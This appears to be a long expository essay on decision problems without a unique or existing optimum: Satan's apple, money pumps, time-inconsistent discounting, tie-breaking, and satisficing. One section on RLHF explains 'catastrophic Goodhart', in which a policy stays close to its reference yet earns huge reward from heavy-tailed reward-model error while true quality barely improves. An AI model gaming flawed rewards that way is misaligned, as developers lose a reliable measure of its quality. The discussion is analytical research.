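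But if binding adds options, an Eve who can bind herself faces a different decision problem, so Meacham sees no reason why her success there should excuse the theory's bad result in the original one. The excuse would be good if no theory could do better without binding, but Meacham's "cohesive" decision theory can. It recommends the act that belongs to the complete strategy with the highest expected utility, judged by the agent's initial beliefs and desires. Since Eve has no best strategy, Meacham lets her use any strategy within a tiny margin of the supremum, such as taking the first 100 pieces and then stopping.

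As Meacham notes, this rule permits Eve to stop but doesn't require it. Stopping after 101 or 102 pieces is also close enough to the supremum, so if she may switch between acceptable strategies, she can put off stopping forever without breaking the rule. To avoid this, she has to settle on one strategy and keep to it. Theories of planning by Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen do require her to stop if she has already committed to stopping.

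The Binding Principle would also weaken Arntzenius's 2008 argument against evidential decision theory. The Yankees have a 90% chance of beating the Red Sox in each of ten games. A bet on the Yankees wins 1 or loses 2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins 2 or loses 1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. An evidential decision theorist always bets on the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them wins more and a losing bet loses less. Her expected loss over the ten games is 7. A causal decision theorist ignores the prediction, bets on the Yankees and expects to gain 7. But an evidential decision theorist who could bind herself before hearing any predictions would also bet on the Yankees. By the Binding Principle, the expected loss from betting on the Red Sox would then be no objection to evidential decision theory.

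Meacham is right that the possibility of binding does not make Eve's expulsion less bad. But cohesive decision theory keeps her in the Garden only by requiring her to refuse a piece that she would be better off taking, given her beliefs about her later choices. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether we judge single choices or whole strategies.

### Money pumps and whole sequences

A money pump is a series of trades, each of which the agent is willing to make, that leaves the agent where it started but with less money. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a little for each improvement. If they start with C, a trader can swap it for B, then B for A, then A for C, and collect a fee each time. Philosophers often use such arguments to show that cyclic preferences are irrational.

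Eve is open to a similar scheme, although her ranking of complete selections has no cycle. Suppose she takes every piece, and Satan then unexpectedly offers to undo everything for a fee worth 1. She accepts, because −1 is better than −9. She again has no apple, but is 1 unit worse off than at the start, and Satan can repeat the process. Either Eve has a rational way to avoid this, perhaps through binding, or being open to a money pump does not prove that an agent's preferences are irrational.

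In *Rational choice*, Ahmed proposes a test of an agent's whole pattern of choices. The choices are rational if, in every sequence of decisions, they could lead only to outcomes the agent would have been willing to choose directly from all those available at the start. Suppose a party guest always prefers more wine when comparing two amounts, but would choose exactly one glass from the full range. The host offers her a first glass and, if she accepts it, a second. She will end up with none or two, neither of which she would have chosen directly. If she foresaw this, she would want to commit to one glass in advance.

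Ahmed also applies the test to the "self-torturer", who can accept an unnoticeable increase in pain each week for $10,000. After 100 weeks of accepting, he is a millionaire in constant agony. Ahmed criticises him for continuing to accept, not for preferring each small step to the one before or for rejecting the final result. At each stage he should consider whether he would choose the outcome he is heading for from all those still open to him, and at some point he should decline.

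Ahmed defines the test for sequences with finitely many steps and outcomes. If we extend it to endless sequences, an agent that might leave the offer of 1 open forever fails the test, because it would choose 1 over 0 if given the choice directly. An Eve who takes every piece also fails, because she would never choose expulsion over the first 100 pieces.

On this view, a successful money pump reveals a fault in how the agent's choices along the way fit its ranking of outcomes, but doesn't show that the ranking itself is faulty. Eve's preferences between selections may therefore be sensible. Arntzenius and colleagues would reply that she never faces a decision about her whole pattern of choices. When she reaches piece 37, she loses something by refusing it, and gains nothing in return if refusing changes nothing later. Both judgements can be correct. Eve has good reason to want different dispositions,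 but she has no reason to refuse the piece in front of her unless her present choice can change them.

### Plans that change with time

Eve's ranking of outcomes stays the same, but an agent can also fail to carry out its best plan because its ranking changes over time. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but after 30 days would rather have $100 at once than $110 the next day. A hyperbolic discount that weights a reward d days away by 1/(1 + d) produces this reversal. At first, the $100 is worth 100/31 ≈ 3.2 and the $110 is worth 110/32 ≈ 3.4. Thirty days later, they are worth 100 and 110/2 = 55.

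Lattimore and Hutter work out which discount schemes avoid such reversals. Let d_t^k be the weight that the agent gives at time k to a reward at time t. Its plans stay consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a positive number α_k such that

d_t^k = α_k d_t^1 for every t from k onwards.

The agent may rescale all its remaining weights by the same factor, since this doesn't affect which policy is best, but it may not change their proportions. If the proportion between the weights at two future times changes, we can offer the agent a choice between a reward at one time and a reward at the other, sized so that the old weights favour one and the new weights favour the other. The agent will then reverse its original choice.

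Most discount schemes are sliding, meaning that a reward's weight depends only on how far away it is. Let w_n be the weight of a reward n steps away. The weights of rewards n and n + 1 steps away have the ratio w_{n+1}/w_n. One step later, these rewards are n − 1 and n steps away, so the ratio is w_n/w_{n−1}. Consistency requires the two ratios to be equal for every n, so each weight must be the same multiple γ of the one before. Ordinary discounting with a constant γ is therefore the only consistent sliding scheme, as Strotz showed in 1955.

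Other weighting schemes can be consistent if the weight on each time step stays the same as time passes. An agent that gives weight 1 to every reward up to step 100 and 0 to every later reward never changes its plan, as long as the cutoff stays at step 100.

If the cutoff moves forward with the agent, the agent may put off a reward forever. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that values the present step and the next one equally and ignores everything after that. In their delay problem, acting gives a reward of 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on. The agent first compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at step 2 and decides to wait. At step 2 it also values step 3, so it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. At every step, the best plan by its current weights is to act at the next step, but it never carries that plan out.

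An agent that knows its weights will change can take this into account. In another of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can take a reward of 4 at step 1 and nothing afterwards, or take 1 at step 1 and then choose between 3 at step 2, and 1 at step 2 followed by 3 at step 3. At step 1 it gives the three steps weights of 2, 1 and 2, so taking the 4 is worth 8, taking 1 then 3 is worth 5, and taking 1, 1 and 3 is worth 9. But at step 2 it will give steps 2 and 3 weights of 3 and 1, so it will take the 3 immediately, which will then be worth 9, compared with 6 for waiting. An agent that foresees this should take the 4 at step 1, much as actualists advise Professor Procrastinate to decline. If it could bind itself to a plan, it could get the one worth 9.

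Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game. A policy is an equilibrium if, after every history, no player could do better by changing only its own action. They prove that at least one equilibrium exists if there are finitely many actions and observations, rewards are bounded and the weights are summable. For the agent with the moving cutoff, "never act" is not an equilibrium, because any player could earn a reward by acting. Each player should wait if the next player will act, and act otherwise. The only two equilibria are therefore to act at every odd step or at every even step, if the reward is still there. These give rewards of 1/2 and 2/3 respectively, so the first player would prefer the second equilibrium.

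A small inconsistency does little harm. Lattimore and Hutter show that an agent's loss, measured by its initial weights, is limited by how much its weights change over the period that matters, so rounding errors in a consistent scheme cannot cause a large loss. Discounting can also stop the agent from postponing forever, even while the cutoff keeps moving. If the agent multiplies the next step's reward by 0.9, it waits at steps 1 and 2 but acts at step 3, because acting then yields 3/4 and waiting one more step is worth only 0.9 × 4/5 = 0.72.

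## Checking whether the optimum is unique

If an optimum exists, its value is unique, because a set of numbers has only one supremum. Several policies may attain that value, though, and even a single optimal policy can produce different trajectories. With γ = 0.9, the job seeker who starts with an offer of 30 has only one best course of action, which is to reject it and accept the next offer, but the return is then 74 or 47, depending on chance. Conversely, several optimal policies can produce the same trajectory.

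### Ties on and off the path

Two of the job seeker's policies are worth 60.5 after a first offer of 30: "reject the first offer, accept the second" and "reject 30, accept 60, accept any second offer". They differ only in how they respond to a first offer of 60, which this job seeker didn't receive. Both are optimal when judged by their value from the start. Leike and Hutter's stricter definition requires an optimal policy to attain the best value after every history, including histories the policy would never produce. Only the second policy meets this definition, because a job seeker whose first offer is 60 should accept it.

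If two actions tie for best at a history the agent reaches, optimal policies can differ in behaviour too. Choosing between the two at random, with any probabilities, is also optimal, so there are infinitely many optimal randomised policies. Ties in different states multiply the number of optimal deterministic policies. A finite discounted problem with 10 states and two optimal actions in each has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 optimal deterministic stationary policies.

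In such problems, an agent can therefore break each tie however it likes. Without discounting, this can lose reward. The agent that kept breaking ties by leaving an offer of 1 open earned nothing.

Feinberg notes that inventory problems can have several optimal actions in some states. In the earlier example, restocking and ordering nothing are equally good when the shop's stock is about 15.65. But a shop that starts with no stock, restocks to 20 and sells 10 or 20 units never has that amount, so the tie doesn't affect it.

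Whether actions tie can also depend on the agent's beliefs. Leike and Hutter show that if AIXI maximises reward over a fixed number of steps, some prior makes every policy optimal. With two actions, this prior gives equal probability at each step to the environment swapping them and leaving them alone. The agent's choice then doesn't affect which action the environment is likely to respond to, so every policy has the same expected return. A different, dogmatic prior can make any chosen policy's actions the only optimal ones, as long as the agent has followed that policy so far.

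### Two conditions for a single optimum

In a finite problem with γ below 1, optimal behaviour is unique if one action is strictly best in every state the agent can reach by acting optimally. Any policy that behaves differently has a positive probability of taking a worse action in one of these states, so it is not optimal.

The other condition is that the objective J is strictly concave on a convex set, in which case it has at most one maximum. A set is convex if it contains every point between any two of its members. J is strictly concave if its value at the midpoint of any two different points x and y is greater than the average of J(x) and J(y). If two different points x and y both had the highest value M, their midpoint would be in the set and have a value above M, which is impossible.

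For example, the discounted cake problem has only one best plan for each γ, because the average of two plans is also a plan and the benefit of eating c in a day, c/(1 + c), is strictly concave. In the earlier delay problem with γ = 0.99, delays of 8 and 9 steps could tie because the agent can't wait for a number of steps between 8 and 9.

Strict concavity doesn't guarantee that a maximum exists. The earlier example, 1 − 1/x for x ≥ 1, is strictly concave but has no maximum.

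Ordinary expected return is never strictly concave when there are several policies to mix. Choosing between two policies with a fair coin toss at the start gives exactly the average of their values, so if both are optimal, the mixture is too.

### Discount factors at which the optimal policy changes

For a general discount factor γ, accepting the first offer of 30 is worth 30 + 30γ to the job seeker, and rejecting it is worth 20 + 45γ. The job seeker should accept if γ is below 2/3 and reject if it is above 2/3. At exactly 2/3, both choices are worth 50.

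Feinberg and He call a discount factor irregular if the set of optimal policies changes there. A finite problem has only finitely many irregular discount factors. Policies that are optimal just below or just above one are also optimal at it, so at least two deterministic policies are optimal there.

If two policies are both optimal at any other discount factor, they remain optimal, and therefore tied, over an interval of discount factors. Their values are ratios of polynomials in γ, so they must then be tied at every discount factor. If we find a tie, we can therefore change γ slightly to see whether it disappears.

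The optimal policy need not switch only once, or at all. Suppose an agent chooses between two paths with three rewards each:

| Path A | Path B | Value of A minus value of B | Better path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 4 | 0, 4, 0 | (1 − 2γ)² | A, except for a tie at γ = 0.5 |
| 3, 0, 8 | 0, 10, 0 | (1 − 2γ)(3 − 4γ) | A below 0.5, B from 0.5 to 0.75, A above 0.75, with ties at 0.5 and 0.75 |

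*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has an example like the one in the top row, in which a shortcut is optimal for every γ but other routes tie with it at γ = 0.5. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) cites a result by Lippman that, from a given starting state in a problem with n states, the order of two policies can change at most 2n + 1 times as γ varies.

Sometimes we can show that the optimal policies don't change with the discount factor by solving the problem for just one discount factor. Feinberg and He show that if the optimal value is the same from every state at one discount factor, the optimal policies are the same at all of them. The agent can then do equally well from any next state, so it only needs to maximise its immediate reward. The best immediate reward must also be the same in every state, and an agent that collects it at every step is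 optimal for any discount factor.

The optimal value changes continuously with the discount factor γ, even where the optimal policy switches. By Feinberg and He's bound, raising γ from 0.90 to 0.91 changes the optimal value in each state by at most about 11% of the largest absolute optimal value. Above the highest irregular discount factor, which is 2/3 for the job seeker, every optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) gives the tightest known general bounds on this threshold.

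### A penalty for departing from a reference policy

Developers often train language models with an objective that has a unique optimum. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model learns to produce responses that score well under a reward function based on people's judgements. The objective usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, typically the model before this stage of training. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most implementations as of 2026 use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as the penalty.

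For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability of response y under the reference policy and π(y) its probability under the new one. The KL divergence is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where the sum runs over all responses. It is zero if the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. With r(y) as the reward and β > 0 as the strength of the penalty, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y)r(y) − β KL(π‖π₀).

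*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that J is strictly concave, so it has at most one maximum. Setting its derivatives to zero, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) does, shows that the optimal probabilities are proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β). We can also confirm this directly. Let Z be the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses. If Z is finite, define

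π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only if π = π*. So π* is the only optimum, and its value is β ln Z.

Suppose a model has two possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and rewards 0 and 1, and β = 0.5. The unnormalised weights are 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9 and 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.739. Dividing each by their sum, 1.639, gives probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45. The objective is about 0.25, compared with 0.1 for keeping the reference policy and −0.15 for always giving the better response. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, the better response would have a probability above 0.999.

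The optimal policy is unique here, but the response is still random, because the policy gives each response a positive probability.

The penalty also breaks ties between responses with equal reward. Suppose two responses have a reward of 1 and reference probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and every other response has a reward of 0. The optimum keeps the two in the ratio 3 to 1 for every positive β. As β shrinks to zero, their probabilities approach 0.75 and 0.25. This limit is one of infinitely many policies that are optimal without a penalty.

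*Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to agents that act repeatedly. The method adds a bonus for randomness, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, and shrinks the bonus to zero. It converges to a particular optimal policy, which in one version chooses among the optimal actions with equal probability.

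A cap on the KL divergence doesn't always break ties. In the example with two good responses, a policy that gives only those two, in the ratio 3 to 1, has a divergence of −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. If the cap is 1, policies with slightly different ratios are also allowed and earn the same reward, so the optimum is not unique.

Some developers now leave out the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that recent large-scale training has succeeded without it. Without the penalty, if correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, every policy that gives only correct answers is optimal, whether it always gives the same one or varies them. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected return itself pushes training towards a few outcomes, and that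 a KL penalty only counteracts this.

### When the penalty does not guarantee an optimum

The formula for π* requires Z to be finite. Suppose the responses are numbered n = 1, 2, 3, …, response n has reference probability 2⁻ⁿ, and its reward is n. Then

Z = Σ 2⁻ⁿ exp(n/β) = Σ (exp(1/β)/2)ⁿ,

which is finite only if exp(1/β) is below 2. This means that β must exceed 1/ln 2, or about 1.44.

Above that threshold, there is a unique optimum. Its expected reward is about 5.7 when β = 2 and 38 when β = 1.5, compared with 2 under the reference policy. Below the threshold, there is no optimum. Always giving response n earns a reward of n and has a KL divergence of n ln 2, so the objective is n(1 − β ln 2), which grows without limit as n increases. There is also no optimum at exactly 1/ln 2. Each of these policies then scores 0, but choosing evenly among the first N responses scores log₂ N, which also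 grows without limit.

If the reward is n² instead, no β is large enough for an optimum to exist. Always giving response n scores n² − βn ln 2, which for every β grows without limit as n increases, even though the expected reward under the reference policy is only 6.

The KL penalty fails here because a policy can gain a lot from very rare responses. Suppose the model follows the reference policy, but one time in a million it gives response 10,000 instead. That response's reward of 100 million adds 100 to the expected reward, while the KL divergence is at most 10,000 × ln 2/1,000,000, or about 0.007.

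*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a reward is heavy-tailed and has a finite mean, there is a policy with an expected reward above any chosen level and a KL divergence below any chosen positive limit. A reward is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t above 0.

Uniqueness matters when the reward is an imperfect measure of quality. Suppose the reward is the sum of light-tailed true quality and a heavy-tailed error. A policy close to the reference policy can then get an enormous expected reward from the error while its true quality barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good when people make it a target. They note that such policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, so what a model learns depends on how training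 proceeds.

If quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the optimal policy's true quality without limit. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that quality and error don't seem to be independent in practice.

Scores from two reward models also looked mostly light-tailed in tests, with one ambiguous result. One test was a search for text that would get an unusually high score. Using the best text from that search 1% of the time would raise the expected reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35.

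A real language model can only give responses up to a maximum length, so it has finitely many of them. As Kwa and colleagues point out, rewards then have an upper bound and cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. Z is finite too, so a unique optimum exists for every β above 0, but it may be a bad one. If we cut off the n² example after 10,000 responses and set β = 1, the optimal policy gives response 10,000 almost every time.

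Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with the Rényi divergence of order α > 1,

D_α(π‖π₀) = (1/(α − 1)) ln Σ π₀(y)(π(y)/π₀(y))^α.

The power α makes it costly to raise the probability of a very rare response by a large factor. Zhang and colleagues show that, unless the cap is loose enough to allow only top-reward responses, the optimal probabilities under a cap on this divergence are proportional to

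π₀(y) × max(r(y) − t, 0)^(1/(α − 1)),

where the threshold t depends on the cap. The weights thus grow as a power of the reward instead of exponentially. Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected reward stays bounded for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, which includes the n² example. With α = 2 and a cap of ln 2, the optimum in that example gives response n a probability of 2⁻ⁿ(n² + 4.68)/10.68. Its expected reward is about 16.7, whereas a KL cap of the same size would allow any expected reward, however large.

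Zhang and colleagues also trained a small language model on rewards made heavy-tailed by raising scores to powers of up to 10. They evaluated it with a stronger reward model not used in training. With a KL penalty, a higher training reward did not reliably mean a higher score from the stronger model. With higher-order Rényi penalties, the relationship was more consistent. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that ordinary reward models are heavy-tailed. Neither kind of penalty corrects errors in the reward.

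### Buridan's ass and arbitrary choice

An agent with tied options still has to choose one. In the traditional puzzle of Buridan's ass, a hungry ass stands midway between two haystacks and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. Leibniz accepted that the ass would starve if such a case were possible, but he doubted that perfect indifference ever occurs. He also held that God would not have created any world unless one possible world was the best.

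In *God's problem of multiple choice*, Strickland discusses what God could do if several worlds were equally good and no other world was better. Kant pointed out in an early work that neither of two such worlds could be called "the best". In decision theory, however, both would be optimal.

Strickland argues that the ass has a third option, starving, which it has already rejected as the worst. If it refuses to choose until it has a reason to prefer one haystack, it will starve. But he also thinks it would be irrational to simply pick one. He suggests using what Neurath called an auxiliary motive, such as drawing lots, so that something outside the agent's will determines the choice.

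Rescher also recommends random selection, arguing that an agent that doesn't choose misses a reward. Strickland objects that some choices offer no reward. If a gunman asks a victim which temple to shoot them through and won't fire until they answer, the victim should refuse to answer. The two answers tie, but neither is optimal, because refusing is better than both.

A lottery still requires an arbitrary choice. The ass must decide which haystack heads stands for before it tosses a coin, and it has no more reason to choose one than the other. If it can make that decision arbitrarily, it can also pick a haystack arbitrarily. Going left, going right and tossing a coin have the same expected value, except that tossing is slightly worse if it takes time. The ass is hungry, which is a good reason to eat from the left haystack. It has no reason to prefer left to right, but it can choose rationally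 without one.

Weatherson (2024) argues in *Ties* that working out which options have the highest expected utility is not the same as deciding what to do. In his example, taken from a Bob Dylan song, Frankie Lee can take a ten-dollar note from a pile. He may know that all the notes are equally good and still be unable to decide which to take.

Everyday ties are often only approximate. A shopper who wants a can of chickpeas faces a shelf of nearly identical cans, each with a tiny chance of having gone bad. Looking for the can with the highest expected utility is not worth the effort. Weatherson concludes that it is rational to ignore such small risks and take a convenient can, even if another has a slightly higher expected utility.

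## Choosing when no option is best

When several options tie for best, an agent can pick any of them and lose nothing, but when no option is best, there is always a better option than the one it picks. In John Pollock's 1983 example, quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013), a bottle of EverBetter Wine "continues to get better forever". An immortal owner would always do better to wait one more day, but an owner who always waits never drinks the wine.

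The agent that earns 1 − 1/t by first acting at step t has the same problem. Its values have a supremum of 1, but no policy reaches it, and never acting earns 0.

### Five remedies

The agent or its designer can settle for a nearly optimal policy, or change the problem so that it has an optimum. The table shows how each remedy affects this agent.

| Remedy | When the agent first acts | Reward before any discount or cap | What the remedy gives up |
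| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept any policy within 0.01 of the supremum | Step 100 or any later step | At least 0.99 | Up to 0.01 of value, and a single answer |
| Set a deadline at step 100 | Step 100 | 0.99 | Anything better after the deadline |
| Discount with γ = 0.99 | Step 10 or 11, which tie | 0.90 or 0.91 | Equal weight for later rewards |
| Cap the reward at 0.9 | Step 10 or any later step | At least 0.90 | Any preference between rewards above the cap |
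| Allow only steps 1, 10 and 50 | Step 50 | 0.98 | All the other options |

Only the first remedy leaves the agent's goal and options unchanged. Discounting sacrifices reward here, since the discount factor has to rise to 0.9999 before the best discounted plan earns 0.99. A cap creates an optimum only if some option reaches the cap, so a cap of 1 would change nothing.

Every remedy also requires someone to choose a number, and there may again be no best choice. For example, a deadline at step 101 is better than one at step 100, and one at step 102 is better still.

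It therefore makes sense to check first whether the problem leaves out a real penalty or risk. If the opportunity has a 1% chance of disappearing at each step, a discount factor of 0.99 represents that risk, and acting at step 10 or 11 is optimal. If each step of waiting subtracts 0.0001 from the reward, acting at step 100 is optimal. Waiting from step 99 to step 100 adds about 0.000101, which is more than the penalty, but waiting one step longer adds only about 0.000099.

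An agent that accepts a nearly optimal plan must also keep to it. Suppose the agent plans to act at step 100. When that step arrives, a plan to act at step 200 is also within 0.01 of the supremum. If the agent may switch between acceptable plans, it can put off acting forever, just as Eve may keep taking one more piece of Satan's apple if she can revise her plan.

### Why an infinite supremum gives no guidance

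Arntzenius and colleagues imagine that God lets you live for any finite time you choose. Suppose that n years are worth n/(n + 50) to you. More years are always better, but the supremum is 1. A life of 4,950 years is worth 0.99, so no other choice is better by more than 0.01. Arntzenius and colleagues say that "pick a large number" is vague but useful advice in such cases.

Now suppose that every year is worth 1, however many you already have. The supremum is infinite, so one year and a million years both fall infinitely short of it. Percentages don't help, because no finite number is 99% of infinity. Whatever you choose, another choice is a thousand times better. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that no such guideline is available here without an arbitrary threshold.

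Converting each value v into v/(v + 50) keeps the options in the same order and gives them a supremum of 1, but how many years it takes to get close to that supremum depends on the constant. If each year is worth 1, coming within 0.01 of the supremum takes 4,950 years with a constant of 50 and 495,000 years with a constant of 5,000. The conversion also changes attitudes to risk. Before it, an even chance of 300 years or none is better than a sure 100 years, since its expected value is 150. After the conversion with a constant of 50, the gamble is worth about 0.43 and the sure 100 years about 0.67. Bounding utility this way is therefore justified only if the bounded function describes what the agent wants.

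Even when the supremum is finite, we can't judge whether a shortfall of 0.01 is small without comparing it with a difference that matters to the agent. Multiplying every utility by 1,000 would turn the shortfall into 10 without changing any preference. For the agent that can delay, 0.01 is 1% of the difference between never acting and the supremum.

### Whether any choice is rational

*How to think about satisficing* (Tucker 2016) discusses a genie who grants you any degree of well-being you ask for. Tucker reports Sorensen's view that any choice is irrational when there is no best option. One can support this view with the plausible principle that it is irrational to choose an option while recognising a clearly better one. Portmore similarly concludes that none of the agent's options is permissible in the case of the days in heaven.

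The strongest objection is that, on this view, a person is at fault whether they ask for one unit of well-being or a billion. Someone who accepts the view still needs another standard to choose between the two requests. The view also implies that people are at fault for failing to do something impossible.

Pollock, Slote and Schmidtz all think you can rationally ask for some arbitrarily high degree of well-being. This is harder for Schmidtz to defend, because he accepts a version of the principle that supports Sorensen's view. *Rationality within Reason* (Schmidtz 1992) holds that a choice is rational only if the agent did not recognise clearly better reasons for an alternative. Suppose you are offered $200,000 and $210,000 for your house and would prefer more money. You can't justify taking the lower offer by saying it is satisfactory, because the higher one is too.

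Schmidtz directs this argument at Slote, who thinks that people with moderate desires can rationally take less than the best. In Slote's example, a seller accepts the first good offer even though he could wait a few days for a better one at no cost or risk. Schmidtz replies that accepting the offer seems sensible only because turning down a good offer is risky in real life.

Schmidtz explains how drinking the wine can be rational by separating two decisions. The first is whether to pick a day at all, and the owner should, because picking some day is better than waiting forever. The second is which day to pick, and no day can be defended as the best. The owner might resolve to drink the wine by the end of the year and then choose New Year's Eve.

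This explains why the owner should pick a day, but it supports choosing tomorrow just as well as New Year's Eve. We can explain what is wrong with tomorrow only by comparing the days, and the same comparison counts against New Year's Eve.

Arntzenius and colleagues say that "What should I do?" has no single answer when there is no best option. If the supremum is infinite, they only rank the choices, without asking which are rational. Asking for two years of life is better than asking for one, and asking for three is better still. Ranking also explains what is wrong with drinking the wine tomorrow, since drinking it later would be better. But because there is always a better option, a ranking gives the agent a reason to reject every option without giving a reason to accept any.

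They compare the arbitrary choice of a lifespan to the choice facing Buridan's ass. The comparison is imperfect because the ass's two haystacks are equally good. Schmidtz points out that the owner of the wine is not indifferent between any two days but still has to pick one.

Sorensen disagrees with Arntzenius and colleagues about whether to call an agent irrational for choosing an option that has a better alternative, but they can still agree about how every pair of options compares. An agent that wants to do well can use those comparisons whoever is right.

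The question also arises in theology. If every possible world has a better one, some theists conclude that God may create a world that is less than the best, while some atheists conclude that God has grounds for creating none. Almeida (2006), in *The Unreal Problem of No Best World*, models God's choice as dynamic and argues that it becomes a problem only under certain assumptions about rationality. At least one of these, the Rational Perfection Principle, fails in the relevant models. Almeida concludes that the lack of a best world poses no problem for an ideally rational agent.

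If this is right, God can create a world without being irrational. But the argument does not show which world to create, and a less than ideal agent would need some way to choose one. Kraay (2013) notes in *Can God Satisfice?* that critics of several arguments for atheism rely on the idea that God must create an outcome that is good enough, even if it isn't the best.

### Wanting enough and settling for less

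Satisficing means choosing what is good enough instead of the best. Tucker argues that philosophers use the word for two different things. Someone satisfices if she wants a certain amount of well-being for its own sake, rather than as much as she can get, and knowingly takes a less good option because it gives her that amount. Someone else may want as much well-being as she can get but take less because she has another reason to, which Tucker calls motivated submaximisation. Her reason might be that the better option violates someone's rights or is worse for her family, or that there is no best option.

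If the genie has no limit, both might ask for 9 million units, Suzy because that is all she wants and Mary because she has to stop somewhere. If the genie's limit is 9 million and one, Mary should ask for all of it, but Suzy might still ask for 9 million.

Critics say Suzy is irrational. A better option always gives her some reason to choose it, and they think she may reject it only if she has a reason against it. She has no reason against taking the extra unit. Tucker replies that a reason can justify a choice without requiring it. Perhaps we are required to pursue well-being only until our lives go well, and any further gain is optional. Tucker doesn't try to prove this, but argues that the critics assume the opposite without defending it. He describes the result as a stalemate.

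Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, objects that every moral theory of this kind allows agents to prevent better outcomes for no good reason. For example, if saving four people out of five were good enough, an agent would be allowed to stop someone else from saving the fifth. Tucker answers that the goodness of the satisfactory outcome is itself a reason to choose it, but that reason does little to make preventing the fifth rescue seem acceptable.

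Mary's choice looks incoherent because she aims for as much as possible and then takes less than she could. Tucker suggests that the lack of a best option can make her choice coherent. But by his own account, a countervailing reason against an option must not also justify choosing it. The lack of a best option supports asking for 9 million units, 9 million and one, or just one, so it doesn't seem to count against any of them. It explains why Mary may stop somewhere, but not why she shouldn't stop at one unit. If the supremum is finite, she can solve this by choosing an option within some small ε of it. If it is infinite, she needs a threshold, as Suzy does.

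Satisficing is easier to defend as a way to end a search. To find the best time to stop looking for a house, a buyer has to estimate the chance of finding a better one, how much better it would be, and how much time and money the search would take, while a satisficer only needs a standard for what is good enough. Schmidtz describes a buyer who listed the features he wanted and decided to take the first house with at least 85% of them, which turned out to be the first one he saw. Stopping this way can be the best use of the buyer's time overall, but it doesn't help the owner of the wine, who already knows how every day compares.

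### Obligations without a best world

Theories of obligation that refer to the best worlds have the same problem, because there may be no best worlds. One solution is to adopt the limit assumption, which is roughly that if any worlds meet a given condition, at least one of them is best among them. Theories of conditional sentences use a similar assumption about which worlds are closest to the actual one.

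Another solution is a rule that doesn't mention best worlds. Lewis (2000), in *Papers in ethics and social philosophy*, which includes his 1974 essay on the subject, says that p ought to be the case if some world with p is better than every world without p. He also applies the rule to obligations in particular circumstances, by comparing only the worlds where those circumstances hold. Feldman's rule about what agents ought to do has the same form.

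Lewis's rule has two kinds of consequence for the agent that earns 1 − 1/t:

- The agent ought to act at some time. First acting at step 2 earns 1/2, and never acting earns 0.
- For each t, the agent ought not to act at step t. If it acts then, its first action comes at step t or earlier, so it earns at most 1 − 1/t. First acting at step t + 1 earns more.

The agent can fulfil any finite number of these duties together. For example, if it first acts at step 101, it fulfils the duty to act at some time and the duties not to act at steps 1 to 100.

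This holds for any duties under Lewis's rule, as long as all the worlds are comparable. Suppose that p and q both ought to be the case. Then some world w with p is better than every world without p, and some world v with q is better than every world without q. Suppose w is at least as good as v. Then w must also have q, because every world without q is worse than v. So w has both p and q, and is better than every world that lacks either. (If v is better than w, the same argument works with v.) Therefore "p and q" also ought to be the case, and we can add further duties one at a time in the same way.

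But the agent can't fulfil all its duties. If it acts, one of its duties forbids acting at the step it chose. If it never acts, it breaks its duty to act at some time. Counting broken duties doesn't help it choose, because acting once at step 100 and never acting each break exactly one of the duties listed, although the first earns 0.99 and the second earns 0.

Lewis shows that the limit assumption holds exactly when, in every set of circumstances, everything that ought to be the case can be true together. Narrowing the circumstances can therefore restore a best option. For example, given that the agent acts by step 100, it ought to wait until step 100, and it can fulfil this duty together with all its others.

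Lewis rejected the limit assumption. Kocurek's *Is Stalnaker's Semantics Complete?* discusses Lewis's example of a line exactly one inch long. There is no closest world where the line is longer than an inch, because a line of 1.01 inches is closer to the actual length than one of 1.1 inches, and so on. Stalnaker replied that when every difference in length matters, it is inappropriate to ask what would be true if the line were longer than an inch. Kocurek objects that it still makes sense to say that if the line were longer than an inch, it would be too long for our purposes.

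### How this relates to compactness

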